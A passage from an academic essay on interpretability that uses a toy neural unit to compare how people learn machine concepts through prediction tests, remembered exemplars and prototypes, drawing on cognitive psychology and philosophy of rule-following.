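Some philosophers, John McDowell among them, doubt that an outsider could apply concepts that express values, such as courage, to new cases. They argue that the acts people call courageous may have nothing in common except from the point of view of someone who values courage. If a model's notion of a good answer were like that, learning a fact such as "it likes flowery language" would not help a person much in judging new answers as the model would. But an outsider might learn to imagine a point of view without holding it, as novelists and actors do. It's hard to say whether people could do this for a machine, which may have no point of view to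 imagine.

A different approach is to make the machine's concepts match the person's. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, propose that a model is interpretable for a user only if the two agree on what each concept means. For example, if enlarging a picture of an apple raises the user's score for "size", it must raise the model's score too. This requirement is sensible for engineers building a model around human words, and it would prevent some misunderstandings. But it doesn't help with U, which formed in training and matches no word the user already has.

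### Prediction as a test

Kim and colleagues use predictions to test whether a person understands a machine concept, because understanding can't be observed directly. The person first learns about the concept, perhaps in conversation with the model, and then predicts the machine's answers on new inputs. The score is the share of predictions that are correct. Such tests measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a system's output on inputs they haven't seen it handle.

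The same test would work for a concept from a chess program. The program might show a player examples, quiz her to find gaps in her understanding, and then test whether she can tell if the concept applies to a new board position. If the program can't give the right answer for a position, Kim and colleagues would instead check whether the player's rating goes up. They admit that testing people is expensive and hard to repeat, and suggest that language models could replace the human learners while researchers develop a teaching method.

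Prediction has three advantages as a test. It doesn't depend on the person's feeling of mastery, which Peirce rightly distrusted. When researchers can query the machine, every input has a right answer, which is rarely true of human concepts such as "bachelor". People can also take the same test whether they have examples, typical cases, boundary cases or a definition.

But a person can score high without understanding the concept. U fires for 49% of bars, so a person who always answers "no" scores 51%. For a unit that fires for one input in a thousand, the same answer scores 99.9%. Someone who thinks that U fires whenever length plus brightness exceeds 10 is right for 99% of bars, and the chance that a test of 100 random bars includes none from the odd corner, where that rule is wrong, is about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100).

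A person may also predict well for the wrong reason. Someone might decide that U responds to the total light in a bar, which is its length times its brightness, and predict that U will fire when this is above 25. The theory sounds natural and is right for about 89% of bars, but it fails for long, dim ones. For example, a bar with length 9.5 and brightness 1 makes U fire because the sum is 10.5, although the total light is only 9.5. If the test included few such bars, the person would seem to understand U.

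More careful testing would catch that person, but not everyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match what the network computes at each stage. A person could predict U perfectly for every bar by subtracting the length from 10 and checking whether the brightness exceeds the result, leaving out the corner, while the network adds the two values. That person would be wrong about how the network computes U. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single internal explanation for people to match. Williams and colleagues, who deny that there is one right way to divide up a network, would probably disagree.

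Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression. They say we understand a set of observations when we have something much shorter that lets us reproduce them or predict more of them. By this standard, someone who had memorised U's answers for a million bars would understand less than someone who knew the one-sentence rule, even if both scored the same. They add that compression isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand the original better.

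Conversely, someone can understand a concept and still predict badly. A person may know U's exact rule but have to judge the bars by eye. Almost 10% of all bars have a sum within half a unit of 10, so someone whose estimates of the sum are off by up to half a unit could get nearly that many wrong, about as many as the person with the total-light theory. Long rules can also make prediction hard. Barbiero and colleagues note that a rule with a thousand conditions can be well defined even though no one could work through it. Someone might understand each condition and how they fit together, as we understand a chiliagon (a polygon with a thousand sides), and still do no better than chance under time pressure.

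If people's predictions become accurate once they have a calculator and as much time as they want, their earlier mistakes came from eyesight or arithmetic rather than a misunderstanding of the concept. It is harder to identify people who predict well for the wrong reason. This requires testing them on inputs where the right and wrong reasons give different answers, and asking them to explain their reasons.

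### Six yardsticks

A single score leaves out too much, so we will judge each of the four modes by six measures. The easiest is a person's accuracy on ordinary cases, which for U are bars picked at random from the whole square. Accuracy close to 51% is no better than always answering "no".

Borderline cases need their own test because a random sample contains few of them. A fair test for U would use bars whose sum is between 9.5 and 10.5, and bars just inside and just outside the odd corner. U has a definite answer for all of these, but they are borderline for the learner, who can't classify them by their similarity to clear cases.

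An input is unfamiliar if it differs from everything the person learned from. Someone who studied U only on bars shorter than 9 has never seen the odd corner and has no reason to expect it.

The next test is whether people can combine a concept they have learned with other concepts. For example, we might ask what percentage of the bars longer than 9 make U fire. The right answer is 85%, but someone who doesn't know about the corner would say 95% even if they calculated correctly. Such questions test inference, and they are close to what people need in practice, since people rarely want to know about a unit in isolation.

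A person who understands U should also be able to explain why it fires for a bar with length 7 and brightness 6: the length and brightness add up to 13. They should also be able to say that it would stop firing if the brightness fell to 3. Someone who holds the total-light theory would correctly say that U fires for this bar, but would give the wrong reason. A complete explanation would also cover how the network computes the sum and why training produced the exception, but none of the modes is guaranteed to provide that much.

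Finally, people should be able to detect their own errors, or at least know where to look for them. Suppose two people both believe that U fires whenever the sum exceeds 10. They make the same predictions and get the same score. One of them is certain of the rule, while the other remembers that she has never seen a bar that was both very long and very bright. If they can test the network on one more bar, she is the one likely to choose a very long, very bright one.

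## Exemplars: understanding a concept through its instances

Someone who doesn't know U's rule can still watch the network process a few bars and remember which ones made U fire. The bar with length 6 and brightness 7 did, and the one with length 3 and brightness 4 did not. She then expects a new bar to give the same result as the remembered bars it most resembles. People learn most of their words in roughly this way. Hampton (2015), in *Categories, Prototypes and Exemplars*, notes that children pick up words by hearing them used and rarely get a definition.

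### Sorting by remembered cases

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that a new item reminds a person of similar cases and their labels. The person may also have a summary of the category, but the theory doesn't need one to explain how she classifies the item.

The theory measures the similarity of two things by assigning a number between 0 and 1 to each respect in which they can differ, with 1 for a perfect match and a number near 0 for a glaring difference. Medin and Schaffer multiply these numbers instead of adding them, so one number near 0 makes the overall similarity low. A shop mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but nobody takes it for a human being because it is lifeless.

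Multiplying also means that one close match counts for more than two loose ones. Suppose every mismatch contributes a factor of 0.3. A remembered case with one mismatch and another with three have similarities of 0.3 and 0.027, or about 0.33 in total. Two cases with two mismatches each also have four mismatches in total, but their similarities add up to only 0.18.

Medin and Schaffer tested this on 32 volunteers, who learned to sort nine cards into groups A and B. Each card showed one or two shapes, which were triangles or circles, red or green, and large or small. One card in group A had three of the group's four typical features, and another had only two of those three. Yet people made fewer errors while learning the less typical card, averaging 3.3 against 4.9 for the more typical one. The less typical card differed in just one respect from two other A cards and in at least two from every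 B card. The more typical card differed in just one respect from one A card and two B cards, so it was easy to confuse with the wrong group. Only 19 of the 32 volunteers ever sorted all nine cards without a mistake. The result shows that what people learn from an instance can depend on which other instances they see, though it does not settle whether exemplars or prototypes describe people better in general.

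The last part of another of their experiments resembles how researchers present machine concepts. The experimenter laid out six training cards in two groups, and people sorted new cards while looking at the training cards. Their choices followed the same pattern as when they had relied on memory. So people can be sensitive to close matches even when they don't have to remember the examples.

Nosofsky extended the theory in 1986 to things that vary by degree, such as bars of light. Each remembered bar is a point in a space, and similarity falls with distance. Applied to U, his formula has three steps:

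distance = w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in brightness)

similarity = e^(−c × distance)

chance of answering "fires" = (total similarity to remembered bars that fired) ÷ (total similarity to all remembered bars)

The attention weights, w₁ and w₂, add up to 1 and show how much the person attends to each feature. The sensitivity, c, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula keeps Medin and Schaffer's rule because adding distances in an exponent is the same as multiplying similarities. Each bar counts once for every time the person saw it.

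### Four remembered bars

Suppose someone remembers four bars, attends equally to length and brightness (so both weights are 0.5), and has a sensitivity of 1. We ask her about a bar with length 5 and brightness 6. It differs from the remembered bar (6, 7) by 1 in both length and brightness, so the distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the similarity is e^(−1), or about 0.368. The table gives the other similarities, along with those for a bar in the odd corner.

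| Remembered bar (length, brightness) | Did U fire? | Similarity to (5, 6) | Similarity to (9.5, 9.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 7) | yes | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| (8, 4) | yes | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| (3, 4) | no | 0.135 | 0.0025 |
| (5, 2) | no | 0.135 | 0.0025 |

For the bar (5, 6), the two bars that made U fire contribute 0.450 of a total of 0.721, so the chance that she answers "fires" is about 0.62. That answer is correct, because the bar's length and brightness add up to 11. If she attended only to length, the chance would drop to 0.27, because the new bar is as long as (5, 2), which did not make U fire. She also has trouble near the boundary, where a short, very bright bar at (1, 9.5) makes U fire but her chance of saying so is 0.49.

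The bar (9.5, 9.5) gets 0.94, so she is much surer about it than about (5, 6), but she is wrong. The formula uses only the relative sizes of the similarities, so the score can be high even when they are all small. None of the bars she remembers is much like this one, but those that fired are more like it than the others are.

She may still notice that the bar is strange. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky proposed that people judge whether they have seen something before by its total similarity to everything they remember, regardless of labels. He reanalysed an experiment in which people learned to sort descriptions of people into two clubs. Afterwards, they were most confident about which club the most typical descriptions belonged to, even though they had never seen them. They were most confident of having seen certain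 other descriptions that had appeared often. Nosofsky closely reproduced both patterns from a single set of stored exemplars by adjusting one number.

The total similarity is 0.72 for the bar (5, 6) and only 0.085 for (9.5, 9.5). A person who considers both numbers would answer "fires, but I've never seen a bar like this", which would be a good reason to test the bar before relying on her answer.

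One example from the corner would correct her. If she also remembers that (9.2, 9.6) did not make U fire, her chance of answering "fires" for (9.5, 9.5) falls from 94% to 9%. But the new memory also affects bars outside the corner. The bar (9.5, 8) does make U fire, and she would now give it only a 30% chance. To learn where the exception ends, she needs more examples from around its edges.

She probably won't see a bar from the corner by chance, because twenty random labelled bars will include none about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). A display of only bars that make U fire will never include one, however large it is. If thousands of these bars were plotted on a chart, someone might notice an empty square. Photographs can't be plotted this way, because nobody knows in advance which features to put on the axes.

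A great advantage of remembered instances is that they keep information nobody knew would matter. In Hampton's example, small metal spoons and large wooden spoons are typical, while large metal spoons and small wooden ones are not. A person who remembers individual spoons can recover this link between size and material, but a single summary of the average spoon loses it. Similarly, a good collection of bars that cause firing will show that long bars can be dim but short ones have to be bright.

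People can also use a large random collection to answer questions that nobody had in mind when making it. Among 1,000 labelled bars, about 100 will be longer than 9, and about 85 of those will have made U fire, which correctly answers the previous section's question about combining concepts. It is harder to use examples to explain why U fires. The person who remembers four bars can only say that U probably fires for (5, 6) because it fired for (6, 7), and she may not know which of their shared features matters.

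### What an example is an example of

Photographs are harder to learn from than bars. Someone shown a photograph of a robin on a branch as an example of a machine's "robin" class has to work out whether the class depends on the red breast, the beak, the branch, the blurred background or the photographer's watermark.

In the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account, an example has certain features and also refers to some of them. She calls this exemplification. A paint shop's sample card is rectangular and fits in a pocket, but customers know that it is an example only of the colour. Exemplifying something differs from simply standing for it. We can agree to let a pencil stand for a robin, but the pencil can exemplify the red of a robin's breast only if it is that red. Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, applies Elgin's account to explainable AI (XAI).

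An example always highlights only a few of its features, so people can misread it. They may pick out the wrong features, or pick the right ones but misjudge which things share them, for instance by assuming that robins generally have the features of a few unusual ones. Elgin calls anything that helps people read an example correctly "stage setting". This could be an arrow pointing to the robin's red breast, or a picture of a similar bird that is not a robin. For U, we could put the bar (7, 6), which makes it fire, next to (7, 2), which doesn't. The bars have the same length, so the brightness must have made the difference.

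Mann distinguishes a photograph of an odd-looking bird in a crowd of other birds from a field guide drawing, which shows a typical bird without the clutter. She calls an example like the photograph a "sample", and reserves "exemplar" for examples that somebody chose or designed to show people which features matter. The difference is one of degree, so a clear enough photograph can also be an exemplar.

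Mann argues that most visual explanations of image classifiers offer mere samples. Methods that display pictures from a dataset do little to show people what to look at. A person who sees nine robins will assume that the birds matter, even if the classifier is responding to a watermark. Saliency maps do more, by highlighting the parts of a picture that most affected its classification. But a highlighted patch of a robin's breast could matter for its colour, its texture or its outline, and the map explains the classification of only one picture. She thinks the closest things to exemplars in her sense are the artificial images that researchers construct to get the strongest response from a unit or class. These contain less irrelevant detail, though constraining them to look natural brings some of it back.

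One objection to Mann's proposal is that networks may use features that make no sense to people, as the noisy panda suggests. She replies that people in a hurry also misclassify some of these doctored pictures, and that some units respond to familiar things such as snow or ovens. If a network's features were unintelligible, she says, other ways of explaining its classifications would probably fail too.

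Another objection is that networks learn abstract concepts, while examples are specific. A classifier may recognise a robin at any size and in any pose, but every picture of a robin shows it at one size and in one pose. Mann points out that ornithologists get around the same problem by showing a bird in one pose and relying on people to ignore the pose. This seems right to me, although people know to ignore the pose because they already know a lot about birds, and they have no such knowledge of an unfamiliar machine concept.

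The most important objection for machine concepts is that designing a good example already requires the understanding that the example is supposed to give. Somebody has to know about the missing corner before they can show it to others. Mann answers that an example can also be a source of new understanding if a reliable procedure produces it. She cites Cammarata and colleagues, who studied about 10,000 neurons in an image classifier, partly by creating an image for each one. But such a procedure can find only what it is designed to search for. Applied to U, it would produce a bar at (10, 9) or (9, 10), where U's response is strongest. Both points lie on the edge of the missing corner, but neither shows that the corner is missing.

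### Why a few examples fit many rules

Even a clear set of examples fits more than one rule. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly and does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way as before. The teacher can't correct him by pointing to the earlier numbers, because they fit both ways of continuing.

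Saul Kripke sharpened the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, all her past sums fit both operations. No finite set of sums can show which one she has been using. U is much like quus because it behaves unexpectedly for some inputs.

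Besides what an observer can find out, Kripke asked what fact about a person could make it true that she meant plus and not quus. He thought that appealing to a machine would not help, because machines break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. The question of what was meant doesn't arise for the concept "U fires". Nobody intended U to do anything in particular, and the concept applies to whatever bars make it fire, so nothing U does counts as an error. The person studying U still has the observer's problem, which Räz raised about airplanes and shiny tubes.

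People nevertheless learn words from examples all the time, and they mostly agree about new cases. The usual explanation is that they share a sense of similarity. Quine argued in 1969 that a child could never learn the word "yellow" from examples without some inborn tendency to find certain colours more alike than others. Wittgenstein's pupil seems odd to us because almost nobody finds his continuation natural. So examples can teach a concept when teacher and learner find the same things alike, even though the examples don't logically settle the rule.

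It's much less clear that people and machines share such a sense. People can guess how networks label some doctored pictures, which suggests that they share it to some extent. But Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that standard image classifiers tended to go by texture where people go by shape. Given a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, a classifier would often answer "elephant". Muttenthaler and colleagues found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) that vision models don't capture all the levels, from fine to broad, at which people group things. They brought the models closer to people's judgements by training them to copy a teacher model that had learned to imitate those judgements.

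Nosofsky and Johansen argue that people's sense of similarity also changes, depending on what they attend to and how finely they discriminate. So a person who learns that a classifier relies on texture can start attending to texture too. She can't do this for a feature she doesn't perceive, such as the faint noise in the picture of the panda.

We can see the difference with U. To a person, a bar at (9.5, 9.5) and a bar at (1, 1) are about as different as two bars can be. But U is 0 for both, so they are the same to anything that depends only on U. The bars at (9, 4) and (4, 9) also look quite different, and U is 13 for both.

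### Instances that researchers take from machines

The most common way to choose which instances to show is to run a large dataset through the network and display the top-activating examples, the inputs that most strongly activate a unit or feature direction. This takes little compute and works for any unit. It also seems sensible, since a strong response should come from a clear case.

The bars that make U fire most strongly give a very misleading impression of what it detects. If we display the top nine from 10,000 random bars, all nine will typically have a sum above about 18.7. A bar outside the odd corner can reach that sum only if one of its two values is above 9.7 and the other is between 8.7 and 9. People who see the nine bars will probably decide that U detects bars that are very long and very bright. If they then predict that U fires whenever both values are above 8.5, they will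 be right for 51.25% of all bars, which is hardly better than the 51% they would get by always answering "no". They will miss nearly all the bars that make U fire, and 44% of the bars they expect to make it fire will be in the odd corner.

Showing bars from the whole range of U's responses would help a good deal. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo and colleagues studied how to choose examples when one language model describes the features of another. Descriptions written from the top examples alone tended to be narrow, and examples from the whole range gave better coverage of the weaker responses. But all these examples make the feature respond, so they leave out the exceptions.

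Another method takes an input that a person is curious about and finds its nearest neighbours, the items in a dataset closest to it in representation space. These show which items the network represents as similar, whether or not people would agree. The neighbours depend on which stage of the network we look at. At the earlier stage, which has one unit for length and one for brightness, the neighbours of (9.5, 9.5) are other long, bright bars. At U, its neighbours are all the bars that don't make U fire, including (1, 1). Anyone who saw that list would realise that something unusual happens in the corner, but to get the list they would have to choose a corner bar as the input.

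The remaining method is to find influential training items, the examples that contributed most to a particular output. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews several ways to find them. The best known, proposed by Koh and Liang in 2017, estimates which training items most reduce the network's error on a given input, without retraining the network for each one.

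Yeh and colleagues also describe a technique that rewrites a network's output as a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training items. This closely resembles Nosofsky's formula, in which remembered cases count in proportion to their similarity. People may still find the result hard to follow, because the network computes the similarities, and a training item that contributes heavily to the output may look irrelevant to a person.

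Unlike other kinds of examples, influential items can help explain where a concept came from. If the training items that most affected the network's output for (9.5, 9.5) turned out to be pictures of glare from a faulty camera, labeled as something to ignore, that would plausibly explain U's odd corner.

### Tests of what people learn from examples

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activated part of an image classifier. The images were either photographs from a dataset or artificial images made with a method by Olah and colleagues. People then chose which of two new photographs would activate the same part more strongly. Those who had seen artificial images chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who had seen photographs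 chose correctly 92% of the time and were also faster and more confident. With only one reference image, the scores fell to 65% for artificial images and 73% for photographs.

This result counts against Mann's view that artificial images are the best of the existing methods. Removing clutter should have made the relevant features easier to see, but the cluttered photographs worked better. Exemplar theory suggests a possible reason. The new images were also photographs, so they may have been easier to compare with other photographs than with surreal artificial pictures. The experiment doesn't refute Mann, because she aimed to explain whole classes and it tested smaller parts of a network. But it does show that a designed example can be less useful than a found one, even when it has less irrelevant detail.

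The score of 92% doesn't show that people understood what they were looking at, either, because they had to choose between photographs at opposite extremes. In the same test for U, one bar would come from those that U responds to most strongly, and the other would be chosen at random from those that don't make it fire. Someone who thinks U detects very long and very bright bars would be right at least 98% of the time, though the same belief gave 51.25% when we asked about bars in general.

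Zimmermann and colleagues ran a similar test on nine vision models in 2023, collecting more than 130,000 answers. People did no better with the larger and more recent models than with the 2014 model that Borowski and colleagues had used.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, describes a different problem. They studied units and directions in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at the sentences that activated each one most in four collections of text: questions from Quora, questions paired with possible answers, Wikipedia and books. The top sentences for a unit often shared an obvious theme within one collection, but the theme was often different in another. A researcher who used only one collection would have concluded that the unit represented a simple concept when it represented something much more complicated. Bolukbasi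 and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's representation space and partly to the fact that any collection covers only a small part of the sentences that English allows.

The same thing happens with U. In a collection where every bar has a brightness below 2, only bars longer than 8 make U fire, so people would say that U detects long bars. In a collection where every bar is shorter than 2, they would say that it detects bright ones. Each description works reasonably well in the collection it came from. Testing either description on a second collection, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended, would reveal the mistake.

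Later work suggests that top examples can share a clear theme even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. They used an automatic method to describe the features from examples and score the descriptions, and the scores were similar to those for trained models. This is probably because text is full of patterns, so even an arbitrary mixture of a random network's values may respond to sentences that share a word or topic. A clear theme in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that training gave the network a concept of that theme.

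The examples can also be accurate without showing what a feature does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions of language-model features with what happened when they artificially strengthened those features. Descriptions based on activating inputs often missed the effect on the model's output. Those based on the words a feature made more likely captured it better, and combining the two worked best overall.

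## Prototypes: understanding a concept through what is typical

A person who watches the network process several hundred bars won't remember them all, but she may form an idea of the typical bar that makes U fire, which is fairly long and fairly bright. She can then forget the individual bars and judge a new one by how close it is to this prototype.

### Typicality and family resemblance

People readily say how typical something is. In ratings by Rosch that Laurence and Margolis reproduce, apples scored 1.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2 as examples of fruit, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 7 (very poor). Such ratings also predict how quickly and accurately people categorize things. People confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes about typical things.

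Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed in *Family Resemblances* that the typical members of a concept are those that share the most features with other members. Suppose a concept covers four items, AB, BC, CD and DE, where each letter is a feature. No feature is common to all four, and AB shares nothing with DE. If each feature is worth one point for every item that has it, A and E are worth 1 point each, and B, C and D are worth 2. BC and CD total 4 points each, while AB and DE total 3, so BC and CD should seem more typical.

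In their main experiment, Rosch and Mervis did this sum for real categories. They chose 20 items from each of six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles, and asked 400 students to list the features of six items each, with ninety seconds per item. Two judges struck out features that were plainly false. Rosch and Mervis then ranked the items by their total points and compared this ranking with earlier ratings of typicality. The correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

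Of the six categories, four had just one feature that all 20 members shared, and two had none. But the five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 features in common, while the five least typical, which included the horse and the elevator, had two. Rosch and Mervis thought this explained why people who heard about the results still insisted that all vehicles must share many features, even when they couldn't name any. They were probably thinking of cars and trucks. Someone who knows only typical bars could similarly conclude that U never fires for a short bar, although it fires for one with length 1 and brightness 9.5.

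Photographs of cars, chairs and other everyday objects gave similar results, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.94. All these correlations come from concepts that people already had, so they can't show that shared features make things seem typical. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented categories of letter strings, and found that people more easily learned the strings with more shared letters and later rated them as more typical.

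On a map that placed members of a category closer together the more alike people judged them to be, the items with the most shared features landed near the middle. This supports picturing a prototype as the centre of a cloud of points.

Psychiatrists have used family resemblance in diagnosis. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* describes how the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual let a patient qualify for a diagnosis with a certain number of symptoms from a list, so two patients with the same disorder could have rather different symptoms. But Hampton also recalls a warning that Rosch gave in 1978. She distinguished the fact that people find some members of a category more typical from the theory that the mind stores prototypes, a theory she doubted.

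### Average, representative and ideal

People use the word "prototype" for at least three things. One is the average. The average bar that makes U fire has length 6.61 and brightness 6.61, and U's value for it is 13.2. Both averages would be 6.67 if U had no exception, but the missing corner lowers them slightly.

The average of a concept's examples may not be an example of the concept. Hampton points out that apples can be red, green, brown or yellow, but an apple with all of these colours would not be typical. Similarly, if a unit fires only for bars shorter than 2 or longer than 8, the bars that make it fire can have an average length of 5, but a bar of that length doesn't make it fire. A unit that responds to both cats and cars has the same problem, because nothing useful lies halfway between a cat and a car.

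To avoid this, we can choose the most representative real instance. Suppose a person has seen U fire for the bars (6, 7), (8, 4), (9, 3), (4, 9) and (10, 8). Their average is (7.4, 6.2), which she has never seen, so we choose (6, 7), the closest of the five. Using a real instance matters a lot with photographs, because the average of a thousand photographs of robins is a brown blur.

"Prototype" can also mean an ideal or extreme case. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found in 1985 that the best examples of "foods to eat on a diet" have almost no calories, rather than an average number for diet food. For U, the extreme cases are the bars (10, 9) and (9, 10), where its value reaches 19. Only about 2% of the bars that make U fire give it a value above 18.

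All three can be reasonable answers to "show me a good example", but people go wrong when they mistake one for another. Someone who takes (10, 9) for a typical bar makes the same mistake as the people who saw only U's nine strongest bars.

### Predicting U from its average

Now suppose she receives only the average bar, (6.61, 6.61), and knows that it is an average. She still has to choose how close a bar must be to this average for her to answer "fires". If she chooses 4 units, measured in a straight line across the square, she is right for about 81% of bars, and no other cut-off does noticeably better. That is far more than the 51% she would get by always answering "no", but less than the 89% for the mistaken theory about total light.

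Many of her mistakes occur because U's region is a triangle and hers is a circle. She rejects the long, dim bar (9.5, 1), which is 6.3 units away but makes U fire. She accepts (4.5, 4.5), which is only 3 units away but doesn't make U fire. She also rejects (10, 9), which is 4.15 units away and produces one of U's two strongest responses. She correctly rejects (9.5, 9.5), but only because it lies just beyond her cut-off, and she accepts (9.2, 9.2) from the same corner.

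A second prototype helps a lot. The average bar that doesn't make U fire is (3.45, 3.45). If she goes by whichever of the two averages is closer, she is right for about 98% of bars. But she now gets every bar in the odd corner wrong without suspecting a mistake, because (9.5, 9.5) is about 4 units from the average bar that makes U fire and more than 8 from the other.

An average also doesn't show how a concept's instances are spread out. For example, the instances of the earlier property "the third decimal of U's value is a 7" form about 900 thin stripes across U's region. Their average is practically the same as U's, so someone given only the two averages would think the two concepts were the same.

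Closeness to the average also does not explain why U fires. Changing the bar from (7, 6) to (9, 8.9) makes it less typical, but U's value rises from 13 to 17.9. If U fired because the bar was nearly typical, its value should have fallen.

### Odd numbers

If typicality ratings showed that a concept has no strict definition, people should not be able to rate concepts that plainly have one. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman tested this in *What some concepts might not be* (1983) by repeating Rosch's experiments with four of the usual categories, such as fruit and vehicles, and four with clear definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure.

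People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, just as they did with fruit. They also thought 8 was a better example of an even number than 34. They were quicker to confirm that typical examples belonged to the category. In the last experiment, Armstrong and colleagues first asked new participants whether being an odd number was a matter of degree. The participants said it was not, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

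So typicality doesn't reveal what makes something a member. Armstrong and colleagues sketched a theory in which a concept has two parts, one for identifying members quickly and another that determines what is a member. Grey hair and home-made biscuits help people spot a grandmother, but she is a grandmother because she has a grandchild. Laurence and Margolis give Tina Turner as an example of a grandmother who doesn't fit the prototype. They also object that the second part of the theory needs a definition, and nobody has found one for most everyday concepts.

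Machine concepts can mislead people in the same way. U's value ranges from just above 10 to 19 among the bars that make it fire, but U always either fires or doesn't. So a graded response isn't evidence that a unit lacks a sharp rule. A stronger response also doesn't mean that the input is more typical, since (6.61, 6.61) gives a much weaker response than (10, 9).

### Pet fish

Philosophers call concepts compositional if the meaning of a combination, such as "trout flashlight", depends only on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Prototypes don't seem to combine like this. For example, a typical pet is a furry, affectionate dog or cat, and a typical fish is grey and medium-sized, like a trout. But a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

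In 1981, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised a similar problem with the best-known rule for combining concepts that apply by degrees. The rule gives a combination the lower of the two concepts' scores. A striped apple might score 0.8 as a striped thing but only 0.3 as an apple, because real apples rarely have stripes. The rule then gives it 0.3 as a striped apple, even though it may be a perfect example of one.

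Some combinations of concepts have no prototype. The philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked that there are no typical features of grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists, yet everyone understands the description. In *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996), he and Ernest Lepore defend what they call the Standard Objection, which holds that concepts can't be prototypes because people's ability to form endless new concepts requires concepts to be compositional, and prototypes aren't.

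Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, concede that prototypes are not strictly compositional but maintain that they can still explain what people do with combined concepts. One argument for this view is that people don't combine concepts strictly either. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, draws on his earlier experiments with phrases such as "sports which are games". Some people who denied that chess is a sport still accepted it as a sport which is a game, so they could not have been following a rule that keeps only the overlap of the two categories.

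Hampton's reply defends prototypes well as an account of human thinking, but it offers little help with machine concepts. People know that pet fish live in tanks because they have seen or heard about such fish. Someone who combines two machine concepts has no such knowledge to supply what the prototypes leave out.

Suppose she knows that the average bar longer than 9 is (9.5, 5) and that the average bar that makes U fire is (6.61, 6.61). She wants to know what a typical bar with both properties is like. It is about (9.51, 4.75), which is dimmer than either average. Bars longer than 9 that make U fire can't be brighter than 9, because the exception excludes those, but she can't learn this from the two averages. If she took their midpoint, she would get (8.06, 5.81), which is shorter than 9.

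### The dispute between prototypes and exemplars

People who see only instances might still form a prototype from them as they go. Michael Posner and Steven Keele reported in 1968 that people who had learned distorted versions of a dot pattern could classify the undistorted pattern, although they had never seen it. This result is consistent with their having stored an average, but exemplar theory also predicts it, because the undistorted pattern is close to all the distorted ones. Nosofsky's analysis of the two clubs explained a similar result without any stored prototype.

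By the 1990s, exemplar models usually fit the data better. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda challenged this in *Prototypes in the Mist* (1998), which tracked people as they learned to sort nonsense words into two groups. In some tasks, a group included an exception that looked more like the other group's typical word. Early in learning, prototype models tended to fit people's answers better, and people tended to put the exceptions in the wrong group. With more practice, people learned the exceptions, and exemplar models fit their answers as well as prototype models or better.

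Two years later, Smith and Minda looked at thirty sets of results from experiments that used Medin and Schaffer's nine-card design. They argued that the design made exemplar models look too good. When there are so few cards, and the cards in each group have little in common, people may memorise each card.

Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that the comparisons had put the exemplar model at a disadvantage. People often answer more decisively than Nosofsky's formula predicts, and the formula can be adjusted for this by raising each group's total similarity to some power before dividing. In the earlier example with four remembered bars, cubing the two totals (0.450 and 0.271) raises the chance of answering "fires" for (5, 6) from 62% to 82%.

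A prototype model doesn't need this extra number, because adjusting c can already make its answers decisive. It stores one point per group, so a group's similarity is e^(−c × distance), and cubing that is the same as tripling c. When Nosofsky and Zaki made the exemplar model equally adjustable, it did at least as well as the prototype model. The dispute has never quite ended, partly because both kinds of model have enough adjustable numbers to fit many kinds of behaviour.

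Nearly all of these experiments used simple artificial objects. Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used photographs in *Capturing Human Categorization of Natural Images by Combining Deep Networks and Cognitive Models* (2020). People sorted 10,000 pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, giving more than 500,000 judgements. The researchers then used neural networks to place the pictures in representation spaces. In those spaces, simple prototype models predicted people's judgements about as well as exemplar models did.

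One possible reason is that training tends to pull each category into a compact cluster, which an average describes well. If so, the result is due partly to the networks, as well as to the people. It also provides little evidence about exceptions such as U's odd corner, because a compact cluster has no such corners.

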